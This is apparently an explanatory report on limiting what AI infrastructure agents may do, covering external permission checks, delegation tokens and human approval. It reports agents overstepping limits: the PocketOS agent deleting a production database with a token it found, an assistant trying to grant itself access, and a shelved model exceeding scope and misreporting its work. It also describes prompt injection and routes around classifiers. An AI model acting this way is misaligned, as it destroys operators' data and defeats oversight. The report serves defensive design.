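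Guidance to banks doesn't reach the developers of the models their agents run on. If 50 firms use agents from different vendors that all run on one model, its developer may be as critical to them as their cloud provider, but no financial supervisor can examine how it tests an update unless it has been designated. International Adviser's *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services* quotes the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, as warning that a single failure can spread when the same providers serve thousands of firms. The same risk applies to a shared model. Regulators should use firms' registers to find out which models the firms' agents depend on, and designate any developer whose faulty update could stop repairs at many firms on the same day.

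## Defining and enforcing an agent's permissions

The payment processor has decided that its agent may restart a few servers at a time, must wait for approval before changing a route, and may never delete storage. If the processor holds an EU licence, it must also show its regulator that it controls every change to its systems. To enforce these limits on the agent, the processor needs a program outside the model that checks each command before it runs and refuses any that would break them.

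### Identity, permission and instructions

When a request reaches the control plane, the provider first checks who sent it (authentication) and then whether that sender may take the requested action (authorisation). Programs usually prove their identity with a token, a string of characters that works like a key. A valid token proves only identity. The distinction between the two checks matters more with agents because they sometimes request actions that nobody anticipated.

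*A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, a November 2026 opinion piece in Biometric Update, describes a test of an assistant that could file requests for access to company data. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day. The assistant tried to change the permission itself instead of filing a request as it was supposed to. Its sign-in was genuine and nobody had attacked it, so only the permissions attached to its identity could have stopped it.

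Many operators also write limits, such as "never delete production data", into the instructions that the model receives with each task. This makes the model produce deletion commands less often, but if it does produce one, the surrounding program will still run it, and the provider will carry it out if the token allows. Suppose an instruction cuts deletion attempts from 1 in 100 tasks to 1 in 10,000 (both figures are invented). An agent with 2,000 tasks a month would still attempt a deletion about once every five months. An attacker can raise that rate by planting text in a log or incident description that the agent reads (prompt injection).

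A limit enforced outside the model blocks a forbidden command regardless of the text that led to it. ITWeb's *Every agent is a database user* sums up how this differs from prompt instructions as "The prompt is not a control", and gives the example of a deletion that took nine seconds.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small American company that makes software for car rental firms to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, the date given by the AI Incident Database, Cursor, an AI coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database.

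The company's founder, Crane, published an account the next day titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when a credential didn't match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud host. It looked for a token to do this and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove domain names, but it also worked for deleting volumes. The volume held production data, and a single command deleted it, apparently with its backups.

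Railway's interface required no confirmation for the agent's delete command. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives the company's explanation that the interface handled the command like any request from a deployment script with a valid token. People who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but the older interface the agent used deleted volumes immediately.

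Crane's project rules and Cursor's instructions both prohibited the model from running destructive commands unless the user asked for them. When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it listed the rules it had broken. That answer suggests the model had received the rules, but it is poor evidence of why the model issued the command, because the model wrote it afterwards. Crowell & Moring mention an unnamed company whose agent deleted production data against written instructions. That company is probably PocketOS, so the two accounts shouldn't count as separate cases.

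Crane and Railway disagree about how narrowly Railway's tokens can be restricted. Crane claims that they can't be limited by operation, environment or resource, and a legal commentary on Mondaq repeats the claim. Abdelwahab lists narrower tokens, which cover one workspace, one project or a single environment within a project. PocketOS had a token for its whole account, and Abdelwahab admits that Railway's set-up process made the broadest choice the easiest one. Railway is the better authority on which tokens it offered, but the narrower ones restrict only where the holder can act, and none restricts the holder to managing domain names. Railway also had a sign-in method with finer permissions, meant for outside apps. A token limited to the production environment might still have allowed the deletion.

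PocketOS and Railway, which had been quarrelling in public, now agree that the data was recovered, though no outsider has confirmed that every record came back. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Crane announced the recovery on the Sunday and said that Railway's chief executive had got the data restored within 30 minutes of stepping in. Abdelwahab writes that PocketOS is running again "with all their data". Railway had kept a second set of backups at another location, and its older interface had made the ordinary backups look unavailable. Early reports that suggested three months of data had gone for good are therefore out of date. These include Crane's first post, which describes restoring the system from a three-month-old backup, and The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’*, which reported that significant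 gaps remained.

The recovery came too late to help on the Saturday, when customers arrived at rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day rebuilding reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Some critics said that PocketOS had given the agent too much access. Crane replied, "Didn’t give it access, it found it", the Australian Computer Society (ACS) reports. The distinction makes no difference to an operator, because an agent can use every token it can read. The role an administrator assigns covers only part of what the agent can do, so the operator also has to search the agent's machine, files and chat history for other keys. There may be many, since organisations have 45 non-human identities for every human one, and one in 20 has full administrative rights, according to ITWeb.

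Railway now delays every deletion by 48 hours, whichever interface the request comes through. The delay would have spared PocketOS a weekend of disruption, although the agent could still have sent the deletion command.

### Models that work around obstacles

Better models won't necessarily need fewer external limits. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn’t quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some tests, the model also gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done.

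Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model could carry on with a task without asking the user's permission, and sometimes used outside tools or services when this could be unsafe. It had also become better at finishing difficult tasks instead of stopping early. Jain said that it was hard to get the balance right. It is hard for infrastructure agents because an operator wants the agent to try another source of logs if one is unavailable, but not to try another credential when one doesn't work, as the agent at PocketOS did.

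OpenAI never released the model to the public, and neither article reports how often it exceeded its scope. But the finding shows that a new version can be more capable than the last one and worse at staying within limits. An operator that relies on instructions might learn this from an incident after an update. If the limits are external, the operator would see more refused requests, so it should compare the number of refusals before and after each model change.

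### Roles, attributes and denial by default

The simplest external limits are the roles that people, programs and agents hold on the control plane, a method called role-based access control. An auditor can easily list who holds each role, but a role stays the same whatever is happening. Suppose the processor has three sites and wants its agent to move traffic only away from a failing site. With roles alone, it would need one role for each of the six possible moves between sites, and someone would have to switch the right one on at the start of every incident and off at the end.

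Attribute-based access control replaces these roles with rules about facts, or attributes, that the system looks up when a request arrives. A rule could let the agent move traffic away from a site with an open incident if the other site has room. Such a rule works only if the facts are accurate and the agent can't change them. If the agent can open an incident ticket, a rule that permits rerouting "only during an incident" doesn't limit it. Most large systems combine the two methods, using roles to define general permissions and attributes to set the conditions on them.

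With either method, the system should deny by default, refusing any request that no rule allows. This matters more for agents than for scripts, which send only the commands that someone wrote into them. Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure*, describe how Microsoft controls the agents that help run its own network. They found that agents regularly tried to use tools outside their assigned set, because the models produced calls to abilities the agents didn't have.

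Denial by default should cover the values inside a command as well as the command itself. One of the study's sample policies blocks any environment whose name starts with "prod-", which would stop a change to "prod-east" but not to "production-east" or "live-east". Another lets the holder query only three listed data centres, which is safer because a new or misspelt name fails the check.

An agent with few permanent permissions will sometimes need more. Temporary elevation gives it a wider role for a limited period. Microsoft's network operations limit elevation for configuration changes to eight hours. That is reasonable for an engineer, who may make a few dozen changes in a shift, but an agent sending one command every five seconds would send 5,760 in that time. An operator should therefore limit the number of commands as well as the hours, or follow AWS, whose elevated session covers only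 the operation that a person has approved.

Teams increasingly write these rules as code that a program can evaluate. In Microsoft's system, the team that owns a tool keeps its policy in version control, and a change takes effect within 30 seconds of a reviewer accepting it. A bank can use the change history to show that someone independent approved a category of action in advance, as DORA's rules on changes seem to require. The operator can also test a proposed policy on last month's requests to see which decisions would change.

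Infrastructure agents often make repairs by editing configuration files, and an agent that can edit its own policy file can give itself more permissions. The operator should keep policies in a repository the agent can't write to, and shouldn't let another agent review changes to them.

### Effective authority

Each of these rules covers part of the picture. An agent's effective authority is what it may do once the limits on its user, on itself and on the situation have all been applied:

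effective authority = user's permissions ∩ agent's limits ∩ situation's limits.

The symbol ∩ means "intersection", the actions that belong to all three sets. An action missing from any one set is not allowed, so an agent with a narrow role gains no permissions when a senior administrator uses it, and a junior engineer gains none by using a powerful agent. When limits are amounts, the smallest one applies.

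Suppose the processor's North site is failing and the agent proposes to move 250 payments a second to the South site. The on-call engineer who started the agent may move all 800 payments a second, the agent may move at most 400 in one change, and South has room for 300. The effective limit is the smallest of these, 300. The table shows how the request goes through the six checks that Malik and colleagues describe, in the same order, using rules invented for this example.

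| Check | The processor's rule | Request to move 250 a second |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The engineer's session and the agent's own identity must both be valid | Passes |
| Platform | The engineer must belong to the operations group | Passes |
| Tool | The agent may use the routing tool but not the storage tool | Passes |
| Function | The agent may read routes, and may change them with approval | Passes, if an approval is attached |
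| Parameters | Listed sites only, and at most 400 payments a second | Passes |
| Situation | Open incident at the site of origin, and enough room at the destination | Passes, since South has room for 300 |

A request to move 350 payments a second would pass the first five checks and fail the last, although the engineer and the agent are each allowed to move that many. A request to delete storage would fail at the third check, even if the engineer could delete that storage by hand. The system repeats all six checks for every command, because a single check when the agent starts would not detect South filling up later.

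Limiting an agent to the permissions it shares with its user also requires a user. When an alert starts the agent at 03:00, there may be no engineer whose permissions could limit it, and under Microsoft's design the agent may then be unable to act.

When Azure SRE Agent borrows a user's permissions, it can use the union of its own permissions and the user's, rather than only their intersection. A single administrator sign-in may therefore lift restrictions that a customer carefully placed on the agent's role. The customer should decide which users may lend their permissions and for which operations, or block such requests altogether.

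### Microsoft's own network

The July 2026 study by Malik and colleagues, who all work at Microsoft, is useful because it describes a live system, while most writing on agents' permissions describes only designs. Over eight months, the system controlled more than 20 agents and more than 60 playbooks, which worked with over 30 tools and served 123 people across hundreds of data centres.

The permissions have five layers, applied after an identity check: platform, tool, function, parameters and the situation at the time. Malik and colleagues consider the parameter layer essential. Without limits on parameters, an agent allowed to look up devices could map the entire network through permitted requests. Most refusals happened at this layer.

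Under the strictest rule, agents may read data from the core systems and network devices, but the system blocks them from writing to either. An agent that finds a repair must hand it to a playbook. Agents also can't start the procedure in which several people approve a high-risk change. Only a person may connect to a device directly, and only in an emergency.

This arrangement preserves much of an agent's value in diagnosis but prevents it from inventing repairs. If no playbook fits, a person has to step in. The agent can still cause harm by choosing the wrong playbook or running it on the wrong device, but reviewers can rehearse what each playbook does. For the payment processor, this would mean replacing the agent's permission to restart servers with permission to run one restart playbook, capped at three servers in ten minutes. I think most operators should start there, because most repairs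 that an agent makes often enough to be worth automating can be scripted.

Malik and colleagues report no unauthorised writes in eight months. The system detected and blocked 47 attempts by agents to exceed their privileges, and wrongly refused 0.3% of legitimate operations. The checks took 3.2 milliseconds on average. At the hypothetical processor, where 200 payments fail every second, fewer than one payment would fail during an average check. Automatic checks therefore add very little delay compared with waiting for a person.

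These results are encouraging, but they are the company's own, and no outsider has checked them. The paper also reports the number of daily operations inconsistently, as thousands in the abstract and 450 in a table of results. The gap may exist because the abstract includes playbooks and the table seems to leave them out. But the paper counts only 1,474 playbook runs in its measurement period. If that period was the full eight months, there were about six runs a day, and each would have needed hundreds of operations to close the gap.

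The absence of unauthorised writes partly follows from the design. Agents had no permission to write to the core systems, so an unauthorised write there would have required a fault in the checks. It is good news that none appeared, but the count would still be zero if an agent had picked the wrong playbook and taken a data centre offline, because that write would have been authorised. The paper doesn't report how many playbook runs made a problem worse. According to one of its tables, agents could write to monitoring data and to corporate and engineering systems, though another table implies they were read-only everywhere. If the incident tracker is one of the systems they could write to, agents may be able to create the "active incident" that some of the rules require.

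The 47 blocked attempts are weaker evidence than they seem. Even if the attempts were independent, blocking all 47 rules out only a failure rate above about 6%, at 95% confidence. Many were probably similar, since agents that share a model tend to invent the same abilities. The count also includes only attempts that the system detected. It probably detected them by refusing them, in which case a perfect score is no surprise. Malik and colleagues don't explain how they would have found an attempt that succeeded. A better test would have outside testers send forbidden requests that the company doesn't know about in advance, and count how many get through.

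At 450 operations a day, this rate of wrong refusals would mean only one or two daily, but their timing matters more than their number. Policies cover the situations their writers expect, so wrong refusals will probably be most common during unusual faults, when they would do the operator the most harm. A payment processor should measure the rate during incidents separately.

The study also compares two ways of managing the policies. A central team controlled them for the first three months, and then each tool's owners took over their own. The median time to change a policy fell from 5.3 days to 0.8, and conflicts between policies fell from 8.2 a month to 1.4. Some of this improvement might have come anyway as people learned a new system. Faster changes still help security, because people who wait five days for a narrow permission will be tempted to ask for a broad one or to keep an old token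 in a file. But a team that knows its tool well may know little about security, as Malik and colleagues admit, so Microsoft keeps some central rules that the teams can't override.

### A permitted command that is wrong

Some harmful commands would still pass all these checks. Suppose the processor's agent moves 250 payments a second to South, using a command whose values are all within their limits. South has the capacity, but it is still running last week's software, which can't read the payments table because the latest release changed the table's layout. All 250 payments a second would fail, where perhaps a quarter were failing before. In ten minutes, 150,000 payments would fail.

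The processor can add a rule that both sites must run compatible software, but the next wrong command will involve something else, such as a card network that is about to close its connection to South for maintenance. A rule on parameters can check the number 250 and the name "South", but neither shows whether the software is compatible or maintenance is planned. Malik and colleagues describe a similar limit in their own patterns, which match text and can't express every condition that depends on meaning.

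*Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) gives the example of an agent allowed to issue refunds up to a certain amount. A refund below the limit passes every permission check, even if it needs a manager's consent or the firm has temporarily suspended refunds. The paper proposes AgentBound, a system that evaluates, after the permission check, whether the action should happen now.

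AgentBound uses three independent sources to decide whether an agent may take an action: the ordinary permission, a set of rules signed by the agent's owner, and a service-specific description of what the action does and whether anyone can reverse it. Each source produces a verdict of permit, review or deny, and the strictest verdict applies. If the processor's owner requires a review of every routing change in the hour before settlement with the banks, the move to South must wait for a person to review it, even though the permission check allowed it. That person's approval satisfies the review but can't overturn a denial, so an engineer could not approve a deletion that the agent's role prohibits.

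This is a sensible order of precedence, but AgentBound would catch the old software at South only if someone had written a rule about it and the request described the software correctly. Kaul and colleagues don't explain who verifies that description. They treat the agent as untrustworthy, yet some of their example rules depend on how confident it is, so an agent that is confident but wrong would pass them. They have designed a benchmark for the system but have not yet published results.

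### Evidence before the action runs

Another proposal, *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026), would make the agent prove its facts, based on how institutions treat doctors. Nobody supervises a doctor's reasoning, but a prescription for a controlled drug requires a valid licence, a patient's record and a check for dangerous interactions, each from a separate source. Similarly, an agent could plan freely but would hold no credentials for high-risk actions.

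For the processor's routing change, the procedure would work as follows:

1. The agent tells a central program, the hub, that it wants to move 250 payments a second from North to South. The hub returns a random identifier for this request and a list of the evidence it needs.
2. The agent collects a statement from each source. The monitoring system confirms that South has room for 300, the deployment system confirms which software each site runs, and the approval system confirms that an engineer accepted the proposal. Each source signs its statement with its own secret key and includes the identifier and an expiry time.
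3. The hub checks the signatures, the identifier and the expiry times, and refuses the request if any statement is missing.
4. The hub applies a written policy to the facts. If the policy permits the change, the hub either makes it or issues a token for that change alone.

The agent can't forge a statement because it doesn't have the sources' keys, and it can't reuse yesterday's because the identifier would be wrong. In this example, the deployment system would report that South is running last week's software, so the hub would refuse the move.

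Salfeld-Nebgen's signed evidence is stronger than AgentBound for facts that another system can confirm, such as free capacity or a software version. AgentBound is better suited to the owner's preferences, such as the rule about the hour before settlement, which an outside source may not be able to confirm. An operator could use both, with signed evidence as input to the owner's rules. But Salfeld-Nebgen offers only a trial implementation and two worked examples, and neither proposal has shown how many harmful commands it would stop or how many useful ones it would delay.

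A signed statement can still be false, because the signature proves only who made it. If the generator controller at Google's London data centre had signed its misleading voltage reading, the hub would have accepted it. Two sources provide little more evidence than one if both take their figures from the same sensor, so the processor should trace each statement to its origin before counting the sources as independent.

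Facts can also change between the check and the action. A statement that South had room could be true when the monitoring system signed it and false a minute later, just as the spare capacity in Google's neighbouring zones ran out during the London failure. Salfeld-Nebgen proposes giving such statements a short expiry time or repeating the check immediately before the action. For capacity, the processor could also have South reserve the space when the statement is signed.

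Collecting evidence takes time, and some of the sources may be down during an outage. Because the hub rejects any request that lacks a required statement, a failed monitoring system would stop the agent from making the repair. The processor should require this evidence for routing changes and use the simpler checks for restarts. It should also decide in advance who may make a routing change by hand when a source is unavailable.

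Both proposals assume that the agent has no other way to send the command. PocketOS's agent called the provider's interface directly, using a token it had found in a file, and it would have bypassed either system the same way. Taking away the agent's own credentials helps only if the operator has also removed any forgotten credentials that the agent could find.

True and current evidence can still support the wrong repair. Suppose South has the capacity and the right software, but payments at North are failing because of a slow database that both sites share. Moving the payments to South would not help, and nothing in the statements about South would reveal the problem. Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that an agent may request a permitted action for the wrong reason, or cause harm through a series of permitted steps. An hourly cap on the total traffic moved would prevent some of this harm, and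 Salfeld-Nebgen suggests human review for unusual patterns. The processor should require human approval for routing changes even when all the evidence is valid. The approver should see the agent's diagnosis and the measurements behind it, because the signed statements cover only the repair.

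## Passing authority from people to agents and between agents

Every permission check depends on whose permissions apply. When a payment processor's agent asks to restart a server, the request can carry an engineer's name, the agent's name, or both. The choice affects which commands go through and what investigators later find in the log. It matters even more when the agent hands part of the job to another agent.

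### Three ways to identify an agent

The quickest way to get an agent working is to give it an engineer's login. The agent can then do everything the engineer can, as Kiro could before the Cost Explorer outage. The log records the agent's actions under the engineer's name only. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post, warns that this practice has quickly become common and leaves nobody clearly accountable. Running an agent on an engineer's laptop under the engineer's own account has the same effect.

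An operator can instead give the agent its own account. The log then shows which commands came from the agent, but not who asked for them. The agent also has the same permissions whoever is asking, so a junior engineer can use it to do things their own account forbids.

In the remaining arrangement, the agent acts under its own identity on a named person's behalf, and each request identifies both. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin et al., 2020) calls this delegation and contrasts it with impersonation, in which the system receiving a request can't tell the agent from the person.

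| Arrangement | What the agent may do | What the log shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowed login | Everything the person may do | The person | Nobody can separate the agent's commands from the person's |
| Own account | Whatever the account allows | The agent | People can use it to exceed their own permissions |
| Own identity on a person's behalf | What both the person and the agent may do, if the system applies both sets of limits | Both | It needs a person whose authority is current |

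NIST favours giving each agent its own identifier and credentials and tying them to the user or system that operates it. Microsoft's combined user-and-agent identity works this way. Separate credentials help most when investigating a failure. If an engineer and an agent using the engineer's login ran 40 commands between 03:00 and 03:15, investigators would have to guess from the timing which of them sent each command.

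### A delegation chain, token by token

OAuth is a widely used standard for giving a program limited access to a service without sharing a password. An authorisation server issues tokens, and services accept the tokens meant for them. RFC 8693, an extension by Jones and colleagues, lets a program exchange one token for another that may have narrower permissions or include an additional identity. Many tokens are signed sets of named fields, so an agent can't alter a field without invalidating the signature.

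Suppose that at 03:00 the processor's on-call engineer authorises an incident agent to read logs and restart the checkout service for 15 minutes. At 03:04 the incident agent's diagnosis points to the database, and it asks a database agent to search the logs. The database agent has no reason to restart anything. (The names and times are invented, and this is one of several ways to arrange the exchange.)

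1. The engineer signs in and receives a token with both permissions. One of its fields, may_act, names the incident agent as a program that may act for the engineer.
2. The incident agent sends the server an exchange request containing the engineer's token (subject_token), its own token (actor_token), the type of each, and the permissions and destinations it wants. The server checks both tokens and issues a new one that carries both identities.
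3. At 03:04 the incident agent exchanges that token for a hand-over token, which permits only log reading and lasts five minutes. It sends the hand-over token to the database agent.
4. The database agent submits the hand-over token with its own token and receives one that it can use at the log store.

| Field | Engineer's token | Incident agent's token | Hand-over token | Database agent's token |
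|---|---|---|---|---|
| sub (on whose behalf) | Engineer | Engineer | Engineer | Engineer |
| act (who is acting) | None | Incident agent | Incident agent | Database agent, with the incident agent nested inside |
| may_act (who may act next) | Incident agent | None | Database agent | None |
| scope (permissions) | Read logs, restart checkout | Read logs, restart checkout | Read logs | Read logs |
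| aud (where it is valid) | Authorisation server | Log store, restart tool | Database agent | Log store |
| exp (expiry) | 03:15 | 03:15 | 03:09 | 03:09 |

The hand-over token is necessary because anyone who holds an ordinary access token can use it. If the incident agent sent its own token instead, the database agent could use it to restart checkout. NIST also points to DPoP, an extension that requires the sender to prove it holds a matching secret key, which makes a stolen token much less useful.

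The actor_token field in a token exchange request is optional. If an agent leaves it out, the server may issue a token with only the engineer's name, as if the agent had borrowed the engineer's login. The server should therefore refuse requests from agents that omit the field. It should also verify the sender's identity, since otherwise a thief could exchange one stolen token for others.

A request that lists several permissions and several destinations covers every permission at every destination. That does no harm here, because the log store can't restart anything. But an agent that needs to read one database and write to another should request two tokens, or it may be able to write to both.

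### Why authority must shrink

Each agent in a delegation chain is another program that can make a mistake or fall under an attacker's control. Suppose the incident agent uses five helpers, and an attacker has a 1% chance each year of taking over any one of the six. If all six can restart checkout, the attacker has about a 6% chance of gaining that power. If only the incident agent can, the chance is 1%. (These figures are invented and assume that the takeovers are independent.)

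In *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Tallam (2026) adds that everything further down the chain should require the first person's permission, but that this permission should not be sufficient, so each agent's own limits still apply.

RFC 8693 allows a new token to carry less authority than the incoming token, but doesn't require it. The operator has to configure the server to reject any request for a permission that the incoming token lacks or an expiry time later than the incoming token's. Simple permission strings can express "restart checkout" but are too coarse for limits such as "at most three servers in ten minutes". NIST mentions a newer OAuth extension, Rich Authorization Requests, that can carry more detailed permissions.

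The database agent's token still contains the incident agent's name, but under the standard, earlier actors are listed for information only. The log store may use only the token's main fields and the current actor to decide whether to allow a request. This is sensible because the server could already refuse the incident agent when that agent was the current actor. If services also counted earlier actors' permissions, the database agent might regain the power to restart checkout because the incident agent once had it.

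The history is also weak evidence. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) object in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chain for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that it includes no cryptographic proof of the path the authority took. The server vouches for the whole history, but the incident agent never signs a statement that it passed the job on.

### Revoking a whole chain

If the engineer withdraws permission at 03:05, the database agent can probably keep reading logs until 03:09. Under RFC 8693, a token exchange is a one-time event, so cancelling the old token doesn't automatically cancel the new one. The operator therefore needs a server that records which token came from which and, when one is cancelled, also cancels all the tokens derived from it.

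The cancellation must also reach the services. They can check with the server before each command that a token is still valid, but then every repair depends on a server that may be down during an outage. The server can instead send out cancellations as they happen. Tallam describes a proposed protocol that does this within one second, with security properties that a computer has formally verified. The verification covers the protocol's logic, but not whether messages will get through a failing network.

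Short expiry times are simpler, but an agent sending one command every five seconds could still send 48 in the four minutes after the engineer's withdrawal. Tallam cites a paper by Parakhin that recommends limiting the number of commands instead. If the agent has to renew its token after every five commands, it can send at most five after a withdrawal, however fast it works. In Parakhin's analysis, this approach reduced unauthorised operations 120-fold, though the gain for any operator will depend on how fast its agents work and how long its tokens last. It also increases traffic to the authorisation server, since the agent in this example would renew its token every 25 seconds.

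### Faults at night

An agent can act on an engineer's behalf only while that engineer has an active session, a limitation that Malik and colleagues acknowledge in Microsoft's system. *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper by South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues for the OpenID Foundation, lists how to give agents lasting authority for unattended work among the open problems.

OAuth partly solves this with the refresh token, a longer-lived credential that lets a program obtain new access tokens when the user is absent. But a thief who copies it may be able to use the engineer's authority for weeks. The log would also link the engineer to commands the agent sent while the engineer was asleep or after they had moved to another team.

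The operator could give the agent its own account for a few actions that the accountable owner has approved in advance. No person's permissions would limit the agent, so the account must be very narrow, and the log should record the alert and the rule that allowed each command. A playbook can also run under a system identity, as Microsoft's do, so an alert could start one without using anyone's session. The playbook would help only with faults that someone had foreseen.

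For anything else, the agent has to wake somebody. SpruceID, a company that makes digital identity software, argues that a request for extra permission should contain everything a person needs to judge it. That would help an engineer who has just woken up, but payments would still fail while the agent waited. The processor should let the agent use its own account to read logs and make a capped number of restarts, and have it wake the engineer for routing changes. A refresh token in the engineer's name would give the agent the same access as its own account but make the log less accurate.

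### An approval that outlives its reason

Suppose the engineer authorises a restart at 03:00 because checkout has run out of memory. At 03:06 a colleague fixes the fault by restoring an earlier release. The token remains valid until 03:15, and at 03:10 the agent restarts a healthy service and interrupts live payments. The agent acted within its permissions, but the fault that justified them had already been fixed.

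Tallam compares three times at which a system could check authority. A check when the job starts is simple but misses any later change in authority. A check at each access catches those changes but may stop a job halfway, and part of the work may then have to be undone. A check before the result goes back to the user wastes the work if the check fails. This last check would suit a summary of the logs, but it is too late for infrastructure actions such as a restart, which have already happened by then.

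Tallam prefers checking at each access, which is right for the processor. The restart tool should confirm that the incident is still open and that payments are still failing. In a repair with several steps, it should check only where the agent can safely stop. Otherwise, closing a ticket early could stop the agent partway and leave a database half moved.

Systems can also drop a limit without anyone withdrawing it. On a business AI platform that Tallam observed, the login gateway was supposed to confine each user to one workspace. When it failed to set that limit, it used a general login instead, which gave users wider access. A related interface reported success even when the limit was missing. No attacker was involved. The engineers changed the gateway to refuse a request if it couldn't set the limit. Operators should do the same, but a fault in their login system will then also block the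 agent's repairs.

### The confused deputy

A program is a confused deputy when someone with fewer permissions gets it to use its own permissions for them. Suppose a contractor can file support tickets with the processor but isn't allowed to read payment logs. The contractor files a ticket asking for the last hundred card transactions "to help with diagnosis". The incident agent, running under its own account, copies them from the log into the ticket. Every permission check passes, because the agent is allowed to read logs and write to tickets.

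If the agent handled the ticket on the contractor's behalf, the log store would deny it access to the logs, since the contractor has no permission to read them. This remedy requires an identified requester for every ticket, and the agent will get less done for people with few permissions. It also fails if an engineer started the agent and the agent comes across the ticket while investigating. The agent then has the engineer's authority, and a prompt injection in the ticket can misdirect the agent.

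Researchers have proposed narrower tokens for this problem, including PAuth, a design that Tallam surveys. PAuth uses a task's description to infer which tool calls to expect and with what values. In tests, it reportedly completed every harmless task and raised a warning for every injected attack. It should suit routine jobs, but an engineer who asks an agent to find out why payments are failing can't predict which calls the agent will need to make.

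Another design adds a restriction to the token each time an agent passes it on, and later agents can't remove these restrictions. In tests it rejected all 600 attack attempts, and each check took 0.049 milliseconds. By the rule of three, that result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.5%, even if the attacks were independent and typical of real ones. If the token allows the incident agent to read logs, it also won't stop an attacker from persuading the agent to misuse that access.

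The operator could instead use an AI classifier to judge whether an action is authorised. Tallam reports an evaluation in which the permission system of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, missed 81% of the actions it should have caught. The scenarios were deliberately ambiguous, so the rate in ordinary work is probably lower. But 36.8% of the actions that changed something never reached the classifier, because the agent made them by editing files. An operator who adds a classifier should first make sure that every change the agent can make goes through it.

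### Permitted steps that add up

Suppose checkout receives 800 payments a second and runs on 12 servers that can each handle 100. Three managers each authorise a different agent (a patching agent, a cost-saving agent and the incident agent) to take three servers out of service. If all three agents act at once, the three remaining servers can handle only 300 payments a second, and the other 500 fail. Each agent stayed within its limit, but nobody authorised the removal of nine servers in total.

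Information can add up in the same way. An agent may combine two reports that a user is allowed to read and produce a summary that reveals something neither report does. Tallam cites an attack that splits a legitimate request into parts that are harmless separately but violate security policy together. The attack succeeded 71% of the time across 14 business scenarios.

For the servers, the processor can set one limit across all agents, such as three servers out of service for any reason, and make each agent reserve a place within that limit before it takes a server out of service. Patching would sometimes have to wait, and the incident agent should have priority. The reservation system would have to keep working during an outage. A shared limit helps only if someone has identified the right total to limit, and few operators will think of every total that matters.

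A more general remedy is to record which result led to which action and apply rules to the whole record. Tallam reports that one such system, PCAS, raised policy compliance from 48% to 93% in tests. But all the agents must send their actions through one monitor, which is hard to arrange when the agents come from different vendors. Tallam considers the problem of combined information unsolved in general. Malik and colleagues likewise say their rules for individual agents don't fully cover cases where one agent's output becomes another's input.

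### Published standards and drafts

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published RFC 8693 in January 2020. An operator can already use it to build the processor's chain if one authorisation server handles all the agents and services. OAuth itself and OpenID Connect, a sign-in standard from the OpenID Foundation, are also established.

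Most standards work specific to agents is at the draft stage. Internet-Drafts are working documents that expire after six months unless someone renews them, and they don't necessarily have the IETF's agreement. A June 2026 version of Prasad and colleagues' proposal defines six ways to preserve and check the path of a delegation. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, proposes a consistent way to represent actors across token types.

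*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) takes a more conservative approach, advising on how to apply existing standards to agents. The draft may be influential because its authors include people from AWS, OpenAI and Okta, but it is labelled informational and wouldn't become a standard itself.

Participants at the IETF's 127th meeting, in San Francisco, repeatedly discussed agents, and one exploratory session covered delegation and traceability. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework*, had already proposed combining several OAuth extensions to cover delegation and evidence of users' consent. But Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, points out that much of the discussion at the meeting concerned problems that standards groups have worked on for decades.

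The OpenID Foundation's community group on AI identity leaves protocols to the foundation's working groups. In June 2026 one of these approved two working group drafts (OpenID Foundation, 2026). One covers permission to use tools. The other sets out what should happen when a policy can't authorise an action until someone meets a condition, such as obtaining approval. The second draft would suit the processor's routing changes, but it isn't a final standard either.

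NIST is at an earlier stage. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asked the public how to handle delegation "on behalf of" a person and how to trace an agent's actions back to human authorisation. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST has released a summary of the responses and plans a demonstration project and a practice guide, but it was still collecting comments in mid-November. The project will initially exclude external agents from untrusted sources.

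The gap matters most when a delegation chain crosses between companies. If the vendor's agent gets its tokens from the vendor's own authorisation server, no published standard tells the processor how to verify each earlier step. The processor should accept such an agent only through the processor's own server, which can issue a new token with narrower permissions and cancel it without the vendor's help.

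## Designing human approval and supervision

A valid delegation chain shows that an engineer had the authority to permit a command, but not that the engineer read it or could have recognized that it was wrong. The payment processor has decided that people must approve its agent's routing changes. It now has to design the approval process so that an engineer woken at 03:00 has a fair chance of stopping a bad change.

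### Four forms of supervision

A person can approve each action before it runs, approve a whole plan, watch the agent and step in, or review its work afterwards.

| Form | What the person must see | What the person must know | What the person must be able to do | Suitable actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | The exact command and its effects | How the affected systems work | Reject the command or change its values | Rare and serious ones, such as routing changes |
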